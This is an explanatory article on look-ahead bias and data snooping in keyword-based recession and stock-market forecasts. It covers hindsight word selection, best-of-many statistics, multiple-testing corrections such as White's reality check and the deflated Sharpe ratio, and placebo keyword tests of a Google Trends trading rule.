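# Look-ahead bias in text-based forecasting: how keywords chosen in hindsight inflate backtests

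## How keyword forecasts work and how the future enters a backtest

Look-ahead bias is the overstatement of a forecasting method's past performance that results from using information not available on the forecast date. Text-based forecasts are prone to one form of it because the person who chooses which words to count often already knows how things turned out.

Suppose an analyst in 2026 has a newspaper archive going back to 1990. The analyst counts the articles each month that contain the phrase "financial crisis", compares the counts with the dates of past recessions, and finds that a rising count helps predict a downturn. The articles are genuine and correctly dated, so anyone could have counted the August 2007 articles in August 2007. But the analyst chose the phrase in 2026, and someone making forecasts in 2006 might not have chosen it.

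Surveys and reports record some of what bankers and business leaders worried about in 2006. The Centre for the Study of Financial Innovation (CSFI), a London think-tank, polls bankers and bank-watchers on the risks they see, and its *Banking Banana Skins 2008* (2008) prints the 2006 ranking next to the new one. "Too much regulation" came first in 2006, and macro-economic trends came fourteenth. Liquidity and credit spreads, which ranked first and third in 2008, were not on the 2006 list. According to AP's *Study: Bird flu biggest current worry* (2006), a World Economic Forum report found that business leaders in general were most preoccupied with the H5N1 bird flu virus. The World Bank's *Global risks in 2006* lists the report's four scenarios as an oil price shock, an influenza pandemic, terrorism and climate change.

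The bankers did rank credit risk second and derivatives third in 2006, and both played a large part in what followed. The phrase "financial crisis" was also in print by then, after Asia's in 1997 and Russia's in 1998, so a forecaster in 2006 might well have put it on a list of keywords. But the list would have been long, with terms like "bird flu", "oil shock" and "regulation" on it too, and nothing available in 2006 would have told the forecaster to remove the other terms. The 2026 backtest leaves them out, as if a forecaster had known to do so in 2006.

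### From articles to a forecast

A keyword feature is a number that a forecaster computes from text by counting or weighting chosen words. It takes a corpus (a body of dated text), a word list, a rule for counting, and some scaling that makes one month comparable with another. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2015), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built one of the best-known examples. Their corpus is ten US newspapers from 1985 on. An article counts if it contains "uncertain" or "uncertainty", "economic" or "economy", and at least one policy term such as "deficit", "congress" or "Federal Reserve". Because the volume of print varies, they divide each paper's count by all the articles it ran that month. They then divide each paper's series by its own standard deviation over 1985 to 2010, average the ten papers, and rescale the result so that its mean over 1985 to 2009 is 100:

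$$x_t = c \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{1}{s_i}\cdot\frac{n_{it}}{N_{it}}$$

Here $n_{it}$ is the number of matching articles in paper $i$ in month $t$, $N_{it}$ is its total number of articles that month, $s_i$ is the paper's standard deviation, and $c$ is the constant that brings the mean to 100.

The feature then goes into a forecasting rule. Ferrari and Le Mezo (2021), in *Text-based recession probabilities*, did something close to what the imaginary analyst does. They took the share of US newspaper articles that discussed a recession or slowdown at home, from January 1985 to September 2020, and put it into a probit, a regression whose output is a probability:

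$$P(\text{recession in month } t+k) = \Phi(\alpha_k + \beta_k x_t)$$

The standard normal cumulative distribution function, $\Phi$, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For each horizon of $k$ months, $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are the values that best fit past recessions. In their estimates, when the share of recession articles rises by one percentage point, the probability of a recession four months ahead is about 20 percentage points higher.

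Traders may use a fixed rule where an economist would use a regression. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2014), in *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?*, describe one from Preis and colleagues (2013), which assumed that the market would fall after Google searches for a word rose above their recent average. Other forecasters let an algorithm set the weights. Turrell, Kalamara and colleagues, in *Machine learning the news for better macroeconomic forecasting*, fed counts of many economic words from three British newspapers into a neural network. Older methods fix each word's score beforehand (+1 for "happy", −1 for "sad"). Most of the popular ready-made text measures they tried did not improve forecasts that already used standard economic data, but the network did, mainly in stressed periods. The network also has to learn many more numbers from past data, so a careless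 test can let in future information at many more points.

### Fitted, simulated and live forecasts

A backtest tests a forecasting rule on past data, as if someone had used the rule at the time. Backtests differ in how strictly they limit the rule to information available then.

To measure in-sample fit, the forecaster estimates the rule on the whole history and checks it against the same history. Ferrari and Le Mezo use up to 428 months at once in their estimates. They say that the model conditions each prediction only on information available at time $t$. This is true of the index $x_t$ but not of $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$, whose estimates depend partly on the 2008 recession, so nobody in mid-2007 could have computed the probability that the fitted model assigns to mid-2007.

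Good in-sample fit is also easy to achieve. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) combines 4,356 indicators, all built from GDP figures as they stood at the time, with a range of alarm thresholds. Of the resulting rules, 137,457 catch all 12 US recessions from 1947 to 2021 with no false alarms. A forecaster therefore cannot use a perfect record on that sample to decide which of these rules to trust next time.

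In a pseudo-out-of-sample test, a researcher steps through past dates and makes every choice at each date using only what a forecaster could have known by then. Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson (2026), in *Do Vibes Predict Recessions?*, forecast US recessions this way for every month from August 1999 to May 2026, rebuilding the predictors and re-estimating the model each time. Of the 43 months followed by a recession within six months, their model with only "soft" data (consumer surveys and indexes made from text) gave a warning in 23. It also gave 64 false alarms. Forecasting a recession is harder than recognising one from GDP, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 137,457 perfect rules, but a forecaster should expect a record closer to this model's.

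A live forecaster commits to a forecast before the outcome is known. For *Recession Rumblings*, a May note for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Kliesen (2007) counted stories containing the word "recession" in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's count had jumped in March, yet Kliesen judged that both series "remain at levels consistent with economic expansion". He was right about the spring, but the expansion peaked in December, and the counts as he read them gave no warning. One reading proves little about whether the word predicts recessions. But someone backtesting the same two newspapers today could easily set a threshold low enough to make the March jump a signal, which Kliesen had no reason to do in May 2007.

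### What a forecaster could have known

The forecast origin is the date on which someone makes a forecast, or pretends to have made it. The information set is everything a forecaster could have known and used on that date. What belongs in it depends on when information became available. For example, in its test of next-day stock returns, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) treats a headline published after the 4 p.m. market close as the next day's news. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues note that since 1979 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee dates US recessions, has taken an average of about seven months to announce that a recession has begun and about fifteen to announce that one has ended.

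*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) gives a formal definition of the part of a forecast that comes from outside the information set. It concerns stock-return forecasts made from embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents a text:

$$\hat{y}^{\text{LA}}_t = \hat{y}_t - \mathbb{E}_t[\hat{y}_t]$$

The last term is the forecast that someone at date $t$ would have expected the method to produce. If that person could have computed $\hat{y}_t$ at that date, the two terms are equal, so the look-ahead part is zero. Otherwise, the look-ahead part creates bias when it is correlated with returns that nobody could have predicted at $t$.

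The same definition applies to a word list. In 2006, it was uncertain which list an analyst would favour in 2026. If a lethal flu had come, "bird flu" would look like the natural choice, and after an oil embargo, "oil shock" would. The expected forecast averages over all these possible lists. The forecast built on "financial crisis" differs from that average in the direction of what happened, so hindsight makes a backtest look more accurate than it should, rather than just adding noise.

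### Where later knowledge gets in

Future information most obviously enters a backtest through the word list. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed criticize researchers for testing strategies with words such as "debt", "AIG" and "crisis", which they could only have thought of afterwards. They also found a subtler case, in which researchers started with a harmless word and extended the list using Google Sets, a service that suggested related terms. When Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed entered "finance", the suggestions included "debt". In 2014, nobody could use Google Sets to find out which words were associated with "finance" in 2004. Recursive selection avoids this problem by choosing the list afresh at each forecast origin, using only earlier data.

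Weights can also reflect knowledge of later events, even when no person picks the words. A topic model is an algorithm that groups words by how often they occur together. Given an archive from 1990 to 2026, it may well group "subprime" with "Lehman" and "bailout" because they appeared together in articles from 2008. It would then score a 2005 article on subprime lending as partly about a crash. A language model trained on later text brings in far more such knowledge, so researchers build point-in-time language models, which are trained only on text written before a stated date.

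Scaling is mostly harmless, but Google Trends reports search volume as whole numbers from 0 to 100, with 100 for the highest point in the series. A new record in 2008 therefore lowers the numbers for 2005, and rounding then hides small movements. In the policy uncertainty index, the standard deviations $s_i$ use data through 2010, so the value for 1995 depends slightly on how much each newspaper's coverage varied during the crisis, but this only shifts weight among ten newspapers. The constant $c$ drops out of any regression that the forecaster re-estimates.

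The text archive changes as well. Baker and colleagues compute a daily version of their index from Newsbank, an aggregator of around 1,500 US newspapers, and warn that papers enter and leave it and that the total has grown greatly. A search today therefore covers a different set of papers from the one a subscriber could have searched in 2006. The problem is worse for Google Trends. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed describe backtests on dates before 6 August 2008 as partly "science fiction" because, they say, the data were not reliably available until then.

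The target, meaning the variable being forecast, can also bring later information into a backtest. Given the NBER's average delay, a forecaster in March 2008 could not have labelled January 2008 a recession month, but a backtest that trains on today's list of recessions does. Data revisions also add information that was unavailable at the time. A data vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date. When Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues used later vintages of the conventional economic data in their model, its forecasts improved, but nobody could have achieved that improvement at the time because those vintages did not yet exist.

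The last way the future enters a backtest is through the researcher's choice of period and method, which is also the hardest to see from outside. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed find it "intriguing" that so many academic papers start or stop their samples in 2008, when, according to Kristoufek's evidence, the relation between searches and returns changed dramatically. They admit that their own backtest is biased too, because it needed computing power that did not exist for most of the years it covers.

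Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues similarly admit that although the newspaper articles behind their text indexes were available in real time, economists constructed the indexes later. They therefore reran the test without the indexes. The scores below measure how well a model ranks months by recession risk (higher is better).

| Predictors | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional data only | 0.478 | 0.315 |
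| With surveys | 0.543 | 0.329 |
| With surveys and text indexes | 0.559 | 0.382 |

Removing the text leaves most of the gain at six months but eliminates most of it at twelve. Text may contain real information about the more distant future, or the indexes may partly reflect hindsight. This comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

### Snooping, hindsight and changing words

Data snooping means trying many features or settings on the same data and reporting the best as if it had been the only one tried. It requires no knowledge of history, since an analyst who had never heard of the 2008 financial crisis could test ten thousand phrases against the recession dates and keep the one that fit best. Putting placebo keywords, which have no plausible link to the target, through the same test shows how well the best keyword can score by chance alone.

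The risk of bias also depends on how the terms are chosen, not only on how many are tried. Baker and colleagues compared about 32,000 sets of policy terms and chose the set that best matched the judgments of trained students, who had read the same articles and decided whether each discussed policy uncertainty. They did not consider how the index moved over time when choosing, so the search could not tune the index to recessions. A strict reader can still object that the winning terms reflect later newspapers, because the articles ran to 2012.

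Hindsight selection means choosing words with knowledge of the outcomes used to test them. The analyst who chose "financial crisis" may have tried only that phrase, in which case a statistical correction for the number of attempts would change nothing. The choice would still be biased, because the analyst already remembered the crisis when making it. The choice of "recession" is easier to defend. BNP Paribas recalls a 1990s article in The Economist with an index that counted mentions of the "R-word" in the Washington Post and the New York Times. Anyone who tests that word on the recessions of 2001 and 2008 can therefore point to a choice already in print. To claim that "financial crisis" would have worked, the analyst would need a similar document that predates the events used in the test.

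The way people use a word can also change, which can spoil a feature no matter who chose it or when. Business Recorder's *Banks see too much regulation as big risk*, a news report on the 2006 bankers' survey, describes "huge amounts of liquidity" driving down margins. The worry then was too much liquidity. Two years later the bankers' greatest fear was a shortage, but a count of "liquidity" adds the two uses together. A term that hardly anyone used before the event is even worse for a backtest, because its count stays near zero and then jumps once, and a regression on that sample can show little more than the date of the jump.

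Such changes can hide a signal as easily as they can create a false one. When Baker and colleagues extended their index back to 1900, they added "business", "industry", "commerce" and "commercial" to the economic terms because the longer list seemed to perform better in the early decades, though it made little difference in recent ones. Since 2008, journalists have also used "financial crisis" to date things, as in "the worst year since the financial crisis", so some of the mentions counted now refer to a past crisis.

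Ferrari and Le Mezo had a similar worry about the word "recession". Central banks' bond purchases had narrowed the gap between long and short interest rates, flattening the yield curve, and commentators may have responded by writing about the recessions that followed flat curves in the past. The count would then rise even if the risk of recession had not. They removed every article that mentioned the yield curve and estimated the model again, and their main results held.

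## The statistics of choosing words after the fact

A useless word can look like a good predictor if someone picks it from enough candidates. How good it will look can be worked out in advance, mostly with the t-statistic, which measures how far an average lies from zero relative to the distance that luck alone would usually produce. For a trading rule, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, define it as

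$$z = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{T}$$

Here $\mu$ is the rule's average return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its returns, and $T$ is the number of returns. A rule that earns an average of 0.2% a week over 400 weeks, with a standard deviation of 2%, has a t-statistic of 0.1 × 20 = 2. In a regression, the t-statistic is the estimated coefficient on the keyword feature divided by its standard error.

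If a word has no predictive power, its t-statistic approximately follows the standard normal distribution when there are more than about 20 returns. It exceeds 1.64 about 5% of the time and 2.3 about 1% of the time. A researcher who chooses one word in advance, tests it once and gets 2.3 therefore has fairly strong evidence that the word predicts returns.

### The best of many useless words

The same 2.3 means much less if the researcher tried many words. Suppose that $N$ words are all useless and that their t-statistics are independent. The best one stays below $x$ only if every one does, so

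$$P(\text{best} \le x) = \Phi(x)^N$$

Preis and colleagues tested 98 search terms on the stock market, and their best, "debt", returned 2.3 standard deviations more than the average random strategy. A useless word has a 0.9893 probability of scoring below 2.3, so the probability that 98 useless words all do is 0.9893⁹⁸, or about 0.35. That leaves a 65% chance that at least one of them does as well as "debt" did. The chance rises to 88% if the researcher may also reverse the rule, buying where it said to sell, because −2.3 then counts as a success too.

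Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected value of the best t-statistic:

$$E[\text{best}] \approx 0.423\; q\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right) + 0.577\; q\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{eN}\right)$$

Here $q(p)$ is the number that a standard normal draw stays below with probability $p$, and $e$ is about 2.718. The weight 0.577 is the rounded Euler–Mascheroni constant, and 0.423 is one minus that. The approximation is slightly too high when $N$ is small. For ten words it gives 1.57, while the exact figure is 1.54. The table gives exact values.

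| Useless words tried | Expected best t-statistic | Chance that the best exceeds 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10% |
| 98 | 2.50 | 65% |
| 400 | 2.97 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | nearly 100% |

The expected best t-statistic grows quickly at first and then very slowly as more words are tried. Testing a hundred useless words is enough to produce a result that most readers would take seriously, but going from a hundred to ten thousand raises the expected best by only about 1.35. The choice of word alone would be unlikely to explain a t-statistic of 5, since even 10,000 useless words would produce one only about 0.3% of the time.

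Real words are not independent. Articles that mention "mortgage" often mention "foreclosure" as well, so the two counts rise and fall together and so do their t-statistics. Suppose that every pair of t-statistics has correlation $\rho$. Each one is then the sum of some luck that all the words share, $W$, and some luck of its own, $\epsilon_i$:

$$z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon_i$$

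The shared part moves every word equally and averages zero, so the expected best is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of 100 words is about 1.8 instead of 2.5, the same as for roughly 16 independent words. The chance that the best of 98 exceeds 2.3 falls from 65% to about 24%, still far above the 1% for a single word. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which re-expresses many correlated series as a few uncorrelated ones.

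Correlation can also mislead, because related words can all do well at once through the same luck. A researcher who finds "credit", "loans" and "debt" all above 2 may take them for three confirmations of one idea, when all three may reflect a single lucky draw.

### Why splitting the sample afterwards does not help

Researchers often answer the charge of overfitting by dividing the data and showing that the word "also works" in the second part. This fails if they chose the word with the whole sample in view. Suppose a researcher picked a useless word because its full-sample t-statistic was $c$, and then sets aside a fraction $f$ of that sample as a test set. The full-sample average return is a weighted average of the returns in the two parts:

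$$\mu = f\mu_{\text{test}} + (1-f)\mu_{\text{rest}}$$

Multiply both sides by $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$. The test set has $fT$ returns, so its own t-statistic is $z_{\text{test}} = \mu_{\text{test}}\sqrt{fT}/\sigma$, and similarly for the rest. This gives

$$z = \sqrt{f}\,z_{\text{test}} + \sqrt{1-f}\,z_{\text{rest}}$$

For a useless word, $z_{\text{test}}$ and $z_{\text{rest}}$ are independent standard normal draws. The covariance of $z$ with $z_{\text{test}}$ is therefore $\sqrt{f}$, and because $z$ has variance 1,

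$$E[z_{\text{test}} \mid z = c] = c\sqrt{f}$$

A word picked because its t-statistic over the full sample is 2.5 thus has an expected t-statistic of about 1.8 in a "test" half. It has a 57% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test there and a more than 99% chance of having the right sign. The luck that produced the 2.5 is, on average, spread evenly across the sample, including the test half. In a held-out fifth, the expected t-statistic is only 1.1 because there are fewer observations, but the expected return per week is as high as in the full sample.

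An analyst who remembers 2008 is in the same position as the researcher who computed $c$, even without having run a regression. Re-estimating the forecasting rule at each past date does not help, because the coefficients then come from earlier data but the word was still chosen with knowledge of later data. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed note that data snooping amounts to having no out-of-sample period, even when the backtest properly slides its estimation and test windows forward.

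A held-out half does work if the researcher chose the word using only the other half. The expected value of $z_{\text{test}}$ is then zero, however high $z_{\text{rest}}$ was. Bailey and colleagues simulated this with trendless random series in place of trading strategies. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. The series with the best first half had a Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 in that half and about zero in the second. When they adjusted the series so that each had the same average over the full period, the best performers in the first half lost money in the second, because early gains had to reverse. They argue that real markets often contain such reversals, which would make choosing the best past performer worse than choosing at random.

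Even an honest split of the data gives less protection as a researcher tests more words. Of 10,000 words with no predictive power, about 500 will pass a 5% test in the first half of the data, and about 25 of those will pass in the second half too. If the researcher reports one of the 25, readers see a word that passed both tests. *VST* (2026), a paper on software agents that search for trading strategies, reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios, and warns that its held-out data protect against look-ahead but not against inflation from selection. That warning applies if the held-out results influenced which 20 portfolios made the list, but the held-out average would need no discount if they were chosen on earlier data alone.

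The surest way to test a strategy is on data that does not exist yet. Bailey and colleagues single out Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of data.

### Three crises and ten thousand words

A t-statistic suits weekly returns, of which there are hundreds, but someone forecasting financial crises may have only three events to learn from. Simple counting is then more informative. Suppose a useless word has a 20% chance of being unusually frequent in the year before any given crisis, independently each time. The probability that this happens before all three crises is 0.2³ = 0.008, so about 80 of every 10,000 useless words will appear to have predicted all three.

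Most of the 80 will be words like "Tuesday" or "orchestra", which nobody will write a paper about. But if one word in twenty sounds economic, about four of the 80 will, and an analyst can plausibly explain how each one reflected the mood before a crash. Each of these economic-sounding words still has only a 20% chance of being unusually frequent before the fourth crisis, the same as any other useless word.

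Counting false alarms shortens the list. If the analyst also requires the word to have been at normal levels in each of 20 calm years, a useless word passes with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. That leaves about one word of the original 10,000 with a perfect record. An analyst who is free to adjust what counts as "unusually frequent", or to call a false alarm a near miss, can easily put a few more back on the list.

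Correlation between words makes the number of useless words that appear to warn of every crisis more variable, but the expected number is still 80, because expected counts add up whether or not the words move together. Some histories would yield very few such words and others several hundred. More crises would lower the expected number, but slowly, and it would take eight crises to bring it below 0.05.

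### Corrections for the number of words tried

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 98 words and an overall level of 5%, the best word needs a one-sided p-value below 0.05/98, or a t-statistic of about 3.3 instead of 1.64. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the word is useless. The correction is valid however the words are correlated, but it is much too strict when they are nearly copies of one another.

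White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, avoids this by estimating from the data how well the best of these particular words would do by luck. Where a forecast comparison such as the Diebold–Mariano test sets one model against a benchmark, White's test asks whether the best of many models beats it. It takes as input a benchmark forecast, such as the historical average, and the record of every word tried, date by date, including the failures. The researcher then proceeds as follows:

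1. For each word $k$, compute how much more accurate its forecast was than the benchmark at each of $n$ dates, and average these differences to get $\bar d_k$. The test statistic is the largest value of $\sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k$.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing dates at random from the real one, in runs of consecutive dates so that links between one day and the next survive. Use the same dates for every word, which preserves the correlation between words.
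3. Compute each word's average advantage in the artificial history and subtract $\bar d_k$, so that no word has any true advantage there. Record the largest result, again multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$.
4. Repeat this 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the best word does at least as well as the best word did in reality.

The researcher must also choose the average length of the runs in step 2. Longer runs suit data in which one day's value depends more on the previous day's.

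White applied the test to daily returns on the S&P 500 from June 1991 to May 1994. He compared 3,654 models, one for every set of three out of 29 indicators that traders compute from past prices. The best model predicted the market's direction correctly on 54.7% of days, against 50.8% for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when it was treated as the only model tried, but 0.204 under the reality check. This means that about one search in five would find a result this good even if none of the models were actually better than the benchmark.

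White also tracked the p-value during the search. It dropped whenever a new best model appeared and otherwise rose slowly, though it stayed flat for modest stretches because many of the models made similar forecasts. Searching through many similar models therefore raises the p-value less than the number of models suggests. With enough data, a model that truly predicts will still pass the test. White hoped that researchers in different places could continue one another's searches, each passing on the best statistic so far and its simulated counterparts. They would have to use the same data, benchmark and random draws.

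Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability uses the same inputs but corrects a weakness in step 3. White's test subtracts every word's average advantage, $\bar d_k$, and so treats even the worst words as exactly as good as the benchmark. A researcher could then make a good word look like luck by adding hundreds of terrible ones, since each might come out best in the artificial histories. Hansen first divides each word's average advantage by its standard error, so that erratic words do not dominate. A word that scores below $-\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, or about −1.95 for White's 758 days, keeps its poor average in the artificial histories and so rarely comes out best. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) states that this re-centring improves the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a word that really works.

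A trader can use a correction that does not require every failed rule's daily record. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, adjust a strategy's Sharpe ratio for the number of strategies tried and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The first step is to compute the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ useless strategies would be expected to reach:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\cdot E[\text{best}]$$

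The second factor comes from the best-of-$N$ formula above, and $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. The second step compares the strategy's own Sharpe ratio, $\widehat{SR}$, with this hurdle instead of with zero:

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\widehat{SR}-SR_0}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \frac{1 - A\,\widehat{SR} + (K-1)\,\widehat{SR}^2/4}{T-1}$$

Here $s$ is the standard error of the Sharpe ratio. It accounts for skewness ($A$), which measures how lopsided returns are, and kurtosis ($K$), which measures how often extreme returns occur. A strategy with small steady gains and an occasional large loss gets a lower score than its Sharpe ratio alone would suggest. The inputs are $\widehat{SR}$, $T$, $A$, $K$, $N$ and $V$. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 0.95 or more corresponds to passing a 5% test.

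In *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026), the best of 901 rules for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.423. Any value below 0.5 means that the strategy's Sharpe ratio was below $SR_0$, so this rule did slightly worse than the best of 901 useless rules would be expected to do.

The hurdle can be very high when the sample is short. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports 545 recorded trials and 139 test days, which put $SR_0$ at 0.26 per day for one of its strategies, or about 4.1 a year. That is far above the Sharpe ratio of any strategy in the paper. Bailey and colleagues use the same relationship to calculate how many strategies a researcher can try before a high Sharpe ratio is likely to arise by chance. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent strategies should expect to find a useless one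 with an annual Sharpe ratio of at least 1. With two years of data, the limit is seven.

The result then depends on an accurate value of $N$, which Bailey and colleagues say researchers almost never report. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes $N$ and $V$ from a ledger that automatically records every strategy its search evaluated, rather than from the author's estimates. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses the effective number of independent trials to avoid penalising near-duplicates. The approaches are compatible, since a researcher needs the full ledger to work out how many of its entries were really different.

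### Words that nobody tried

All these methods correct for words that someone tested, but choosing words in hindsight leaves no record of the rejected alternatives. An analyst who chose "financial crisis" may accurately report a single trial, having ruled out "bird flu" and "oil shock" from memory before running any test.

A longer list of the same kind makes little difference. Suppose the analyst runs White's reality check on 20 phrases, including "subprime", "bailout" and "credit crunch". The artificial histories show how well the best of 20 such phrases would do if picked without hindsight. But the analyst picked all 20 knowing about 2008, so the test has no unbiased phrase to compare them with. Because the phrases rise and fall together, they also count as only a few independent attempts, so the test barely raises the p-value.

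One remedy is to widen the list to everything the analyst might have chosen. Sullivan, Timmermann and White did this for trading rules in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*. An earlier study had tested 26 rules. Sullivan and colleagues expanded that set to represent the full universe from which the rules came, then ran the reality check on 100 years of the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The equivalent for text would be to test every word in a dictionary.

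A sceptic can also assume the worst case, in which memory picked the best of 10,000 words. A Bonferroni correction would then require a t-statistic of about 4.4, and a word that cleared this threshold could be credible even if it was chosen in hindsight. However, the true number of options is far larger than any dictionary because it includes phrases and combinations of words. With three crises, no word can pass, because even a perfect record of three warnings has a p-value of 0.008 and the correction requires 0.000005.

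### When theory narrows the search

The best defence of a hand-picked word is that the analyst had a reason to pick it. Nobody who studies banking crises would think "orchestra" as likely to predict one as "credit", and a method that treats the two words alike discards that knowledge. To see how much this can matter, take some invented but reasonable numbers. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 words truly predict crises, and that a test passes 80% of true predictors and 5% of useless words. The test then passes 80 true predictors and 495 useless words, so only 14% of the words that pass are true predictors. If the analyst instead uses a sound theory to pick 20 words, half of which truly predict crises, the same test passes on average eight true predictors and half a useless word, so 94% of the words that pass are true predictors.

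Choosing keywords from theory avoids look-ahead bias only if the theory, and the researcher's confidence in it, predate the outcomes in the test. An economist who came to believe after 2008 that credit booms cause crises has already used 2008 as evidence. Testing the word "credit" on 2008 counts that evidence twice, so the backtest adds no support for the theory, though the theory may well be right.

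People are also good at finding reasons after the fact. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 rules that bought or sold at a fixed point each month. The best rule entered on the eleventh business day, held for four days, and had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. Judged on its own, it appeared to have less than a 1% chance of being worthless. Anyone who has heard of paydays or monthly fund flows could easily explain this result, even though the data contained no real pattern.

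A theory published before the events is better, but an analyst can still use hindsight to choose which old theory to test. Bankers in the 2006 survey named credit risk before the crisis, but they ranked regulation higher. An analyst who takes "credit risk" from that list and omits "too much regulation" is choosing with hindsight. A fair test would use the whole list, with weights that someone could have assigned in 2006.

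Even a theory fixed in advance usually settles the subject but not the details. A forecaster who starts from the theory that credit matters must still decide whether to count "credit", "credit crunch" or "leverage", whether to use headlines or full articles, and how large a rise should count as a warning. Bailey and colleagues calculate that seven independent yes-or-no choices of this kind give 128 versions of a strategy, and that the best of 128 useless versions has an expected t-statistic of about 2.6. A theory fully protects a backtest only if the analyst wrote down the words and the counting rule along with it.

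## Placebo tests of search keywords on the stock market

Google Trends reports how often people search for a term, relative to all Google searches, for each week since 2004. In 2013 Tobias Preis, Helen Susannah Moat and H. Eugene Stanley used it to test a trading rule for the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and found that trading on searches for "debt" would have returned 326% over seven years. Two other researchers then tried the rule on the names of diseases, classic cars and arcade games, and found that one of the arcade games did better than "debt".

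### The rule and the 98 terms

Preis, Moat and Stanley published their test as *Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets Using Google Trends*. It runs from January 2004 to February 2011 and covers 98 search terms, each traded separately. Moat, Curme and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Wikipedia Usage Patterns Before Stock Market Moves*, set out the procedure in full when they reused it. At the end of each week $t$, the trader compares the search volume $n(t)$ with its average over the three weeks before:

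$$\Delta n(t) = n(t) - \frac{n(t-1)+n(t-2)+n(t-3)}{3}$$

If $\Delta n$ is positive, the trader sells the Dow short at the close of the next week's first trading day, which makes money if prices fall, and buys it back a week later. Otherwise the trader buys the Dow and sells it a week later. The trader always has a position in the market and makes up to 104 transactions a year. The test does not include transaction costs.

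Trading on searches for "debt" would have returned 23.0% a year, compared with 2.2% for holding the Dow, according to Mind Matters (2020), which criticizes the study. Preis told CNNMoney (2013) that following only the buy signals, or only the sell signals, would also have done well. According to Warwick Business School's summary, the proposed explanation is that worried investors look for information before they agree to sell at lower prices.

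Preis and colleagues gave two reasons to think that this was more than luck. They compared each term with traders who buy or sell at random every week, which gave "debt" its score of 2.3. They also found that more financial terms tended to do better. Their list mixed words like "gold", "markets" and "unemployment" with "kitchen", "color" and "garden", as Science News' *Web searches for money words anticipate market moves* reported.

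With 98 terms, luck alone would probably produce a score as high as the 2.3 for "debt". The runner-up, "color", scored 2.2. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed point out that the two scores are statistically indistinguishable, yet the paper and the press discussed only "debt". The finding about financial terms is harder to dismiss because it concerns the whole list, but it depends on how the researchers chose and ranked the terms.

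### How the terms were chosen

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed gave two different accounts of how Preis and colleagues chose their keywords. In 2013 they wrote that the words came from editions of the Financial Times dated August 2004 to June 2011. In 2014 they wrote that Preis and colleagues had extended a vague set of finance words with Google Sets, which suggested related terms. The second account fits better with *Searching Choices* (Moat, Olivola and colleagues, 2016), which two of the original researchers, Moat and Preis, co-wrote. *Searching Choices* explains that the researchers used the newspaper to measure how financial each word was, dividing its frequency in the Financial Times by its frequency on the internet as a whole.

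Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed objected to Google Sets because its suggestions reflected the day someone used it. Using the newspaper could also bring in later knowledge, and in 2013 they objected that newspapers from 2011 helped to choose words for trades in 2004. If the newspaper only ranked the words, this second objection applies to the ranking but not to the list. The Financial Times presumably printed "debt" more often than usual during the financial crisis, and those years count towards the word's financial relevance. Some words may therefore rank as highly financial because of the same events that moved the market, and part of the link between relevance and returns would then come from how relevance was measured.

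Someone listing a hundred financial words in 2004 might well have included "debt", but would have had no reason to trade on it rather than on "bonds" or "credit".

### Ailments, classic cars and arcade games

To see how much picking a winning keyword can matter, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed collected the names of 200 ailments, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games, all known before 2004. They applied the same rule with a few changes, trading SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, from Monday's close to Friday's and comparing each week's searches with a ten-week average.

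| Word list | Highest t-statistic | Lowest t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ailments | 2.4 ("bone cancer") | −2.1 ("multiple sclerosis") |
| 100 classic cars | 2.4 ("Shelby GT 500") | −1.9 ("Chevrolet Impala") |
| 100 arcade games | 2.7 ("Moon Patrol") | −2.1 ("Moon Buggy") |
| Original 98 terms | 2.0 ("investment") | −1.5 ("labor") |

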